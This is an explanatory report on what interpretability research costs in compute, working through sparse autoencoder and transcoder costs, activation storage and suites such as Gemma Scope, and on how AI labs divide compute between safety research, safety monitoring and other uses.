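# What interpretability research costs in compute, and whether AI labs give safety research enough

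## What is interpretability research, and what counts as safety compute?

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes the procedures the finished model follows, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. That takes a lot of computation. In the largest projects, researchers run a model over billions of words, record its internal activity and train further networks on the results.

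The chips that do this work could also train the next model or serve paying customers. The amount of compute that interpretability uses therefore matters in a wider dispute about whether companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give enough compute to safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out whether they do. Compute here means the computation done by AI chips, measured in operations, chip-hours or money.

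### Inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer is a block of arithmetic with its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the list, called the residual stream, to a shared memory because each layer adds its results without erasing what earlier layers put there. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens, so the list for "plays" can include the information that the player is Michael Jordan. Another part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token that could come next.

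The numbers a model computes while processing its input are its activations. Most neurons, which are single units in an MLP, respond to more than one thing. The same neuron might respond to legal citations, Korean text and the names of birds, so a researcher who sees it activate can't tell which of them the model has detected. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. This works because a list of several thousand numbers can form a huge number of patterns that barely overlap, and because any one passage involves only a few of the concepts the model has learned.

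Three tools for dealing with this come up repeatedly in discussions of cost.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few of them. These features often correspond to concepts that a person can name.

A transcoder is related to an SAE, but it imitates what a part of the model computes, typically an MLP, while an SAE only re-describes the activations at one point. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which a feature for the man and a feature for sport combine into a later feature for basketball talk. A cross-layer transcoder imitates the computation across many layers at once.

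A probe is a much simpler tool, a small classifier that detects one property, such as harmful intent, in the model's activations. Researchers can train one without changing the model. But detecting a property shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

Because of that last limitation, the work continues after a researcher has a list of features. Sawant and Krejčí describe a cycle in which researchers split a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it, for instance by altering some activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If it doesn't, they revise and repeat the cycle. Each round requires more runs of the model.

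### Counting compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb convert the size of a model and the amount of text into FLOP:

- running a model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token;
- training a model costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

The 2 arises because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition for each token the model processes. Training needs that forward pass plus a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute because it calculates how the error depends on the activations as well as the parameters, so it adds another 4. Both rules leave out some of attention's computation, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

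GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, makes a convenient example. It has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's own figure was about 3.1 × 10^23, so the rule does well here.

A FLOP count says nothing about time or money until one knows how fast the chips run in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, make the conversion this way:

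chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Multiplying by the hourly price of a chip then gives the cost. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. For ordinary training on Nvidia's H800, a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35%, and they assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, repeating GPT-3's training would take about 350,000 chip-hours and $700,000. A thousand chips would finish in about two weeks. The ends of their ranges give anything from $0.4 million to $1.8 million, which is a fair indication of how loose such estimates are. (OpenAI used older and slower chips, so none of these is what it paid.)

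Interpretability researchers usually study a model that someone else has already trained, and they only have to run it to collect activations. Running GPT-3 over a billion tokens takes 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train it. On the same assumptions, that takes about 400 chip-hours and costs less than $1,000. More of the expense comes from training SAEs or transcoders on the activations, and the 6-FLOP rule applies to that training.

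FLOP counts don't include the cost of storing activations. GPT-3's residual stream holds 12,288 numbers per token at each of its 96 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 25 kilobytes per token, so storing one layer's activations for a billion tokens takes about 25 terabytes, compared with a few gigabytes for the text itself.

### Where a lab's compute goes

The most recent breakdown comes from Anthropic, which filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK). Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) allowed up to $640 million for free access to Claude and estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training,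 research and the company's own use of its models.

For earlier years the best figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the money and hardware behind AI.

| Company and period | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion (26%) | $5 billion (74%) | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion (40%) | $4.1 billion (60%) | Epoch AI |
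| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion (27%) | at least $5.93 billion (66%) | Tom's Hardware |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs over several years. The 2025 row is based on press reports. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so its 2024 shares may no longer hold.

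Still, in all three rows more than half of the compute goes to uses other than serving customers, and most of that doesn't go to training released models either. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, the ones that produce a model the public can use, made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%, with wide error bars. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and the experiments' share of the FLOP is probably smaller, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than a big training run does.

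Interpretability and other safety research belong in this large experimental part. I would call it research compute, but the published totals also include other things, such as employees' everyday use of the models. These breakdowns don't show how much compute safety research receives.

Inside the companies, research teams have to request chips. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers outside the language-model effort often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that account and said long-term, foundational research still accounts for most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be true, since research as a whole could get most of the compute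 while each project outside the language-model effort gets little.

In an interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said that OpenAI's leaders give large blocks of compute to a few big bets, perhaps three to five for each research organisation. Managers also get flexible pools to use as they see fit. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter.

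According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its chips as a single resource for all workloads and doesn't disclose how it divides them. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in an interview that Sozai transcribed as *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* that each team presents what it would do with the compute, and the discussion centers on return on investment. He said the company keeps a minimum for model development even when that makes customers harder to serve. He also said the compute employees use internally could bring in billions of dollars if Anthropic sold it. Safety teams at such a company compete with uses whose value is much easier to measure in dollars.

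### Three meanings of "safety compute"

In its narrowest sense, safety compute is compute used for safety research, meaning experiments that try to understand models, find out how they fail and develop better ways to control them. This includes interpretability research, and it included the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In 2023, OpenAI promised that team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

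Safety operations, as distinct from safety research, are the routine running of monitors, filters and pre-release tests. The compute they need grows with the use of the models, whether or not anyone learns anything new. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that in some recent launches up to 16% of total compute had gone to "safety reasoning", in which one model checks content against a written policy. The company extended its monitoring in 2026, after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, convinced it that sealed-off test environments weren't enough by themselves. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitors, isolated environments and safety reviews at every stage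 from research to public release.

The third meaning covers training that shapes a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The same training can make a model more polite, more useful and less willing to help with a crime, so there is no obvious way to say how much of the compute is for safety. Chen named "alignment and post-training" together as one of OpenAI's main areas of research. A lab that counted all such training would report a far larger figure than one that counted only the study of risks. Sawant and Krejčí argue that this training can produce good behaviour on the surface without any guarantee about the reasoning underneath. That concern is one of the main arguments for interpretability research.

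How compute is classified can also change when research is put to use. The experiments that produce a probe for harmful intent are safety research, but once the company runs that probe on every conversation, running it counts as operations.

Published figures for safety compute differ partly because they count different things and partly because they are percentages of different totals. For example, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research. Adding 20% makes monitoring a sixth of the combined compute. If the monitored work made up a quarter of a lab's compute, monitoring would add 5% to the lab's total, none of which would be available for interpretability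 research such as training a sparse autoencoder.

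## How much computation does one sparse autoencoder take?

Training one SAE on a mid-sized open model takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, including the computation needed to run the model and collect its activations. At the chip prices used above, this costs about $65. Handling the activations is harder than doing the arithmetic, because saving them all takes more than 10 terabytes. Training one SAE with a much larger dictionary on a frontier model can cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

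### From text to activations

This section uses Llama-3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, as its example. The model has about 8 billion parameters in 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on every layer of this model and described the process in enough detail to follow.

They sampled text from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and cut each document off after 1,024 tokens. They then ran Llama over the text and recorded its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Later layers don't affect those activations, so a researcher studying the middle of the model can stop each run about halfway through.

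The next step is to shuffle the activations. Tokens from the same document tend to have similar activations, so an SAE that received them in order would train on long runs of near-duplicates. One solution is to save all the activations to disk, at 8,192 bytes per token, and read them back in random order. He and colleagues at Fudan estimate that, for an SAE like theirs, this takes about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that can deliver at least 500 megabytes per second. They avoided this by keeping a temporary buffer. Llama fills the buffer, and the SAE trains on random draws from it. Once half the buffer has been used, Llama refills it and the program shuffles it again. This way, a single Nvidia A100 chip is enough to train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model, but anyone who later wants a second SAE at the same place in the model has to run Llama again.

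### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE consists of two equations. The encoder turns a list of activations into feature strengths, and the decoder turns the feature strengths back into activations:

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here x is the list of d activations for one token (d is 4,096 for Llama). E is the encoder matrix, which has one row of d numbers for each of the n features. Multiplying a row by x gives a score for how strongly that feature is present. The list b adjusts each score up or down, and σ is a rule that sets nearly all the scores to zero. The result is f, a list of n feature strengths.

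The decoder matrix D has n columns, each a pattern of d numbers, and these columns are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active feature's pattern by the feature's strength, adds the results, and then adds c, a list of d numbers that is the same for every token. The sum, x̂, is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

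The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. S(f) penalizes using many features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Without some limit on the number of active features, the SAE could reconstruct x well from a mixture of features that no one could interpret.

Researchers enforce the limit in different ways. In the simplest version, σ turns negative scores into zero and S is the sum of the feature strengths. This penalty pushes down all the strengths, even those of features that are present. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used TopK, which keeps the k largest scores, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so each token has k active features only on average. With JumpReLU, the SAE learns a threshold for each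 feature, and S is the number of features whose scores exceed their thresholds. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose JumpReLU for the SAEs they trained at Alibaba on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

After training, researchers check the SAE on text it hasn't seen. They usually look at:

- the average number of active features per token;
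- explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always gives the average activation;
- how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x inside it;
- the share of dead features, which never or almost never activate.

The third check matters because a small reconstruction error can still remove something the model needs. Dead features waste compute. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die if they did nothing to prevent it, and they note that only 12 million features were alive in another group's 34-million-feature SAE. By changing the starting values and the loss, they reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their largest SAE.

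### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with 131,072 features on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, using 1.28 billion tokens. The encoder and decoder matrices each hold 4,096 × 131,072 numbers. The lists b and c add only about 135,000 more.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAE parameters | 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 | 1.07 billion |
| Running Llama | 2 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^9) | 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP |
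| Training the SAE | 6 × (1.07 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^9) | 8.2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Total compute | | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Storing all activations | 4,096 × 2 bytes × (1.28 × 10^9) | 10.5 terabytes |

Meta trained Llama-3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training the SAE and computing the activations it trains on together take about 1/25,000 of that.

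On a chip like the H800, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the total is about 32 chip-hours, or $65. Denain and Wu's ranges put the cost between $35 and $160. Researchers at Fudan (He et al.) used 50 million tokens of fresh text for their tests. Running Llama over that much text twice, once with the SAE's reconstruction inserted and once without, adds about 6% to the total.

A utilisation of 25% is a reasonable assumption for this kind of job. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports training times for an SAE with 1.2 billion parameters, slightly larger than the one in the example. The training ran on an Nvidia H100, which has the same peak speed as the H800. A step of 4,096 tokens took 0.127 seconds in low precision and 0.179 seconds in full precision. By the 6-FLOP rule, the chip ran at about 24% of its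 peak speed in low precision and 17% in full precision.

In this example, running Llama takes more than twice as much computation as training the SAE. Adding features to the SAE increases the computation for training but not for running Llama, and the two are equal at about 330,000 features. An SAE with a million features would have 8.6 billion parameters, more than Llama itself.

### What a larger budget buys

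A bigger dictionary trained on more data reconstructs activations better, but the improvement is slow. Gao and colleagues, who were the interpretability group of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published an early measurement of this on a frontier model. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a curve to the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute:

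L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

L is the reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. C is the compute used for the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 0.09 is the part of the error that more compute doesn't remove, perhaps because some of the activations are noise. The rest is the reducible error.

The formula gives an error of 0.31 at C = 10^−7 and 0.24 at C = 10^−5. This hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible error by 100^(−0.084) ≈ 0.68, cutting it by about a third. Halving the reducible error would take nearly 4,000 times as much compute.

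Gao and colleagues point out a problem with reading this curve as a measure of progress: people train an SAE to find features, and reconstruction is only a means to that end, whereas lower prediction error is what they want from a language model. A larger dictionary also makes reconstruction easier by giving the SAE more patterns to choose from, so some of the fall in error may not reflect better features.

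The number of tokens needed to train an SAE for GPT-4 until its error stopped falling grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. The compute per token grows in proportion to n, so the total compute grows roughly as n^1.65. Ten times as many features therefore take about 45 times as much compute. Larger language models also needed more features to reach the same error.

The largest SAE in the project had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, but if it matches GPT-3's width of 12,288, the SAE had about 410 billion parameters. By the 6-FLOP rule, training it would then take 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train GPT-3, and cost about $220,000. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips most of the multiplications by zero, which could have cut the cost to about a sixth, or $37,000, plus the cost of running GPT-4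 over the text.

Even so, the group stopped before the error had levelled off, citing compute constraints. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute, so the part of the activations that the SAE missed was important to GPT-4.

### Reusing stored activations

The 10.5 terabytes in the worked example is the storage needed if the SAE trains on each activation only once. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tested how well an SAE can be trained by storing fewer activations and reusing them.

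One study trained BatchTopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active features per token. It tested four dictionary sizes and total training budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens. For each combination of dictionary size and budget, it varied the number of unique activations, from one pass over fresh data to 128 passes over a small buffer, for a total of 96 training runs.

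In every case explained variance rose quickly as the buffer grew and then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues looked for the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best result. They tested only buffers that doubled in size, so they report a range that runs from that buffer to the next one up. With the budget of 1.28 billion tokens, they found:

| Features | Best explained variance | Unique activations needed | Storage reduction |
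|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.653 | 20–40 million | 32–64 times |
| 32,768 | 0.681 | 40–80 million | 16–32 times |
| 65,536 | 0.703 | 80–160 million | 8–16 times |
| 131,072 | 0.720 | 160–320 million | 4–8 times |

Their headline figure, a reduction of 8 to 64 times, is based on the smaller buffer in each range. For the largest dictionary, the range is 4 to 8 times, and the result depends on the tolerance chosen. With a budget of 640 million tokens and half the tolerance, that dictionary needed 160 million activations, a reduction of only 4 times.

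Larger dictionaries probably need more varied training data because they have room for rarer features. If a feature appears on average once in 10 million tokens and appearances are independent, a buffer of 20 million tokens has about a 14% chance of missing it, while for 160 million tokens the chance is close to zero. More passes over the same buffer can't add a feature that is missing from it. In real text, a miss is more likely than these figures imply, since a rare topic tends to come up many times in one document and not at all in thousands of others.

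To describe the value of repetition, Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula from work on training language models with limited text:

T_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique activations, and R is the number of passes the SAE makes over them after the first. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. T_eff is the number of new activations that would be as useful as the U activations with their repeats. A repeated activation is almost as good as a new one while R is much smaller than R*, but further passes add almost nothing once R is much larger.

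Their fit gives an R* of about 24 for the smallest dictionary and 8 for the largest. At an R* of 8, eight passes over 160 million activations are equivalent to about 900 million fresh ones. According to their fitted curve, training on that many instead of 1.28 billion fresh activations lowers explained variance by only about 0.003. By contrast, 128 passes over 10 million activations are equivalent to only about 90 million fresh ones.

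The largest dictionary in their grid matches the worked example, so the result applies to it directly. Storage falls from 10.5 terabytes to 1.3, or to 2.6 with the larger buffer. Llama processes only 160 million tokens, which takes 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 2.0 × 10^19. The SAE still trains on 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats, so its own training takes the same compute as before. The total is 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, a little over a third of the original figure. This total is calculated from FLOP counts, as Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times.

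The evidence on explained variance is good for this model. The same levelling-off appeared at two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, with other activation rules, and on mathematical text and Python code, though these checks all used 32,768 features. Each setting in the main grid had a single training run. The interpretability tests covered only the three smaller dictionaries at the middle budget, and the results held up fairly well with reused activations. One measure, how often a narrow feature takes over cases that belong to a broader one, got worse with more variety at two of the three sizes. For the 131,072-feature dictionary, explained variance is the only evidence for reuse. Its best explained variance was also still rising between the two larger budgets, from 0.711 to 0.720, so 1.28 billion tokens may be too few for a dictionary of that size.

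Training all 96 of the study's SAEs took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule, 24 times as much as training the one in the example. Runs at the same layer can share activations, and running Llama once over 1.28 billion tokens takes only a tenth as much compute as training the 96 SAEs. SAE training therefore takes most of the compute for a group that compares many settings, even though when training a single SAE, it takes less than running Llama does. At $2 per chip-hour, the 96 runs would still cost only about $450.

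### Cheaper training

The largest reduction in arithmetic comes from skipping features whose strength is zero. Ordinary training multiplies by a matrix the size of the encoder or decoder six times for each token. With 32 active features out of 131,072, nearly all of that work involves inactive features. Gao and colleagues' software skips these operations, except in the encoder's first calculation, which has to score every feature to find the active ones. That leaves one large multiplication out of six, so SAE training in the example would fall from 8.2 × 10^18 to about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The reduction in time is smaller, because chips handle scattered numbers less efficiently than full matrices.

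After that change, running Llama over fresh text makes up more than 90% of the total, so a better SAE design can't reduce the total much. If the researcher also reuses 160 million activations, the total drops to about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, a seventh of the original estimate, and the encoder again makes up a substantial share.

Several groups have tried to reduce the encoder's compute, mostly with small models. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues compute a smaller set of scores and combine them in pairs, so that a feature is active only if both scores in its pair are. In one setting, 8,192 scores produce 16,384 features. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, they cut the encoder's FLOP by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*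 (2024) describes an SAE divided into several smaller ones, with a router that sends each activation to one of them. This design reached a lower error than TopK SAEs with the same training compute.

Picking out the largest scores also takes time, even though it adds little to the FLOP count. *Prof-K* (Dziarmaga, Struski and colleagues, 2026) estimates a cutoff from a small random sample, discards everything below it and searches only what remains. This made each step of BatchTopK training 1.2 to 1.3 times faster on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports training steps 2.9 times faster on 128 chips for cross-layer transcoders, which are much larger than SAEs. Most of the speedup comes from exchanging only the active features between chips. Researchers can also save compute by training fewer SAEs. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity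 Budgets* (2025) presents a single SAE that works with different numbers of active features, which replaces training a separate one for each setting.

Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. During training in full precision, each parameter needs 4 bytes for its value, 4 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 8 for two running averages kept by Adam, the usual training algorithm. The SAE in the example needs about 17 gigabytes for this. An SAE with a million features on Gemma-2-2b needs about 77 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip.

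chanind-goodfire tested how much of this could use fewer bits, on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B. Storing the SAE's parameters in 16 bits, or doing the matrix multiplications in 8, made almost no difference to quality. Storing Adam's running averages in 8 bits as well cut memory to 45% of the full-precision figure at 262,144 features and made training 1.4 times faster. Scores on a standard set of 113 classification tasks hardly changed.

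But on the first tokens of a sequence, where Gemma's activations are unusually large, the reconstruction error was 23 times that of the full-precision SAE. The SAEs hadn't been trained on these tokens, and the standard tests didn't detect the failure. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities set by the remainder, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level with almost no extra computation. With further changes, a million-feature SAE fit on a single H100. That run lasted only 200 steps and shows that an SAE of this size can train on one chip, but the quality tests only covered SAEs with up to 524,288 features.

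Researchers can also shrink the dictionary itself. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) limited each feature's pattern to a few positions of the residual stream, chosen at random before training. On Qwen2.5-3B, using 7 of 2,048 positions per feature gave the decoder 293 times fewer learned numbers. This SAE scored 84% as high as an ordinary one on a test of how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

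That result is less impressive when compared with a simpler alternative. Mendoza-Smith allowed somewhat more positions per feature and compared this version with an ordinary SAE that had the same number of learned values but far fewer features. The ordinary SAE did slightly better on Qwen2.5-3B and clearly better on Llama-3.2-1B. A slower method of finding the active features closed most of the gap at the smaller of the two sizes tested, but it processed only about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the ordinary encoder. Saving storage therefore took considerably more compute.

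## What does it cost to cover a whole model?

One SAE describes one place in a model, so covering every layer takes a suite of hundreds or thousands of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is the suite with the best published cost figures. It took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times as much as the single SAE in the worked example, and would cost about $135,000 at the chip prices used there. A dictionary of every feature in a frontier model could take more compute than training the model did, although nobody knows how many features there are.

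### From one SAE to a suite

The size of a suite is a product:

dictionaries = layers × places in each layer × dictionary sizes × sparsity settings × model versions

Researchers train dictionaries at up to four places in a layer: the output of attention, the output of the MLP, the residual stream after both, and the MLP's computation as a whole, which a transcoder approximates. They use several dictionary sizes because a larger dictionary tends to split a general feature into narrower ones, and several sparsity settings because they have no agreed way to measure how many active features are best. The model versions are usually a base model, which only predicts text, and a version tuned for chat.

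Llama Scope, the suite that He and colleagues trained at Fudan, has 32 layers × 4 places × 2 sizes = 256 dictionaries, all with one sparsity setting and for one model version. If each trained on 1.28 billion tokens, as in the worked example, training all 256 would take 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Running Llama once to supply every dictionary would add only 2 × 10^19 FLOP, for a total cost of about $3,000. Running it again for each dictionary would add 5 × 10^21 FLOP and bring the total to about $15,000.

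Getting everything from a single run would mean saving about 1.3 petabytes of activations. He and colleagues avoided this by using their temporary buffer.

They also found that a researcher can sometimes reuse a base model's SAEs on the chat version instead of training new ones. They applied SAEs trained on the base version of Llama to the chat version, using 4,000 chat histories, and saw no significant loss of quality except after the final layer.

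### Gemma Scope's two cost figures

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs for every layer of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if each sparsity setting is counted separately. The smallest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million features on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

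A typical SAE in the suite, with 131,072 features on the 9B model, took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. The 9B model has 42 layers with SAEs at three places in each, so this one dictionary size needed 126 SAEs at each of about five sparsity settings. One group of eight chips would have needed more than 600 days for all of them, though Google could run many groups at once.

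The project's total compute has two published figures that look quite different. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, while Google DeepMind announced it as about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion tokens, so the two figures work out as:

- 0.20 × (3.1 × 10^23) ≈ 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP
- 0.15 × 6 × (9 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP

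The estimates agree, since applying the 6-FLOP rule to the published list of SAEs, with five sparsity settings each, also gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. About half of that is for the 131,072-feature SAEs on the 9B model. The 15% figure excludes the compute used to produce the distillation labels, which are a larger model's predictions that Gemma 2 9B learned from.

Almost none of the total compute went to running Gemma, because hundreds of SAEs shared the same saved activations. One run of the 9B model over 8 billion tokens takes 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 0.2% of the total.

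Saving the activations took about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of disk space, about 2,000 times the 10.5 terabytes in the example. Lieberum and colleagues stored them at four bytes per number, so one place in the 9B model took about 110 terabytes. By their calculation, storing activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than generating them a second time. Storage also let the researchers retrain SAEs and try new sparsity settings whenever they wanted.

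That calculation reflects Google's own costs. At the chip prices used here, running the 9B model over 8 billion tokens costs about $320 and yields the activations for every layer at once, so a group that rents its disks by the month might do better to regenerate them than to store them. Lieberum and colleagues favour generating activations during training when disk space is limited, disks are slow, or the researchers already know which settings they want. Disk speed matters because a single SAE on the 9B model needs more than a gigabyte of activations per second. The team handled this with shared servers that read the data once and passed it to several training jobs.

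### Gemma Scope 2 and the suites of 2026

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a much larger suite for Gemma 3. It covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. Every layer has SAEs at three places and two kinds of transcoder, one of which has an extra matrix for the part of the MLP's behaviour that is a linear function of its input. Each of these comes in two dictionary sizes and two sparsity settings, which makes 20 dictionaries per layer. The five models have 188 layers in total, so this part of the suite has 3,760 dictionaries, or 7,520 with the chat versions. Four layers of each model also have dictionaries in further sizes and settings, with up to a million features.

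Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. Storage was about five times what the first suite needed. Gemma Scope 2 is, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Google hasn't published a FLOP total.

The chat versions took less compute to train than you would expect from the count, because McDougall and colleagues started from the base model's SAEs and trained them further on Gemma's replies to public collections of user prompts.

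*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, followed in May 2026. It covers every layer of seven models, with two groups of SAEs for each model. Six of the seven have 232 layers in total, which makes 464 SAEs for those six alone. The models include Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The widest dictionaries, with 128,000 features, are for the mixture-of-experts type. The suite is much smaller than Gemma Scope 2, mainly because it has fewer combinations of place, size and sparsity at each layer.

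### Features that span several layers

A suite of separate SAEs can contain the same concept many times, because a concept that the model computes early often stays in the residual stream through many later layers. Cross-layer transcoders address this repetition by letting one feature contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output at that layer and every later one, so it needs a separate decoder vector for each of those layers.

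With the same number of features at each layer, one can count the cost in blocks, where a block is a matrix connecting one layer's features to one layer's activations. A model with L layers needs

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2 decoder blocks.

A cross-layer transcoder for a 26-layer model has 351 decoder blocks, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. Both have 26 encoder blocks, so the total rises from 52 to 377, or about seven times as many parameters. In ordinary training, the compute per token rises by the same factor. Doubling the depth to 52 layers would take 1,378 decoder blocks, nearly four times as many, because the number of decoder blocks grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

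Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic to trace how models reach particular answers. They estimated what it would take to train one on two of Google's open models:

| Model | Features | Tokens | FLOP | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10^20 | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10^21 | 3,844 |

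The hours assume 50% utilisation. At the 25% used elsewhere in this report, the hours double, and the costs at $2 an hour are about $850 and $15,500. The larger job takes 18 times as much compute because it has 2.5 times as many features, 3 times as many tokens, and about 2.5 times as many decoder numbers per feature, because the model is wider and deeper.

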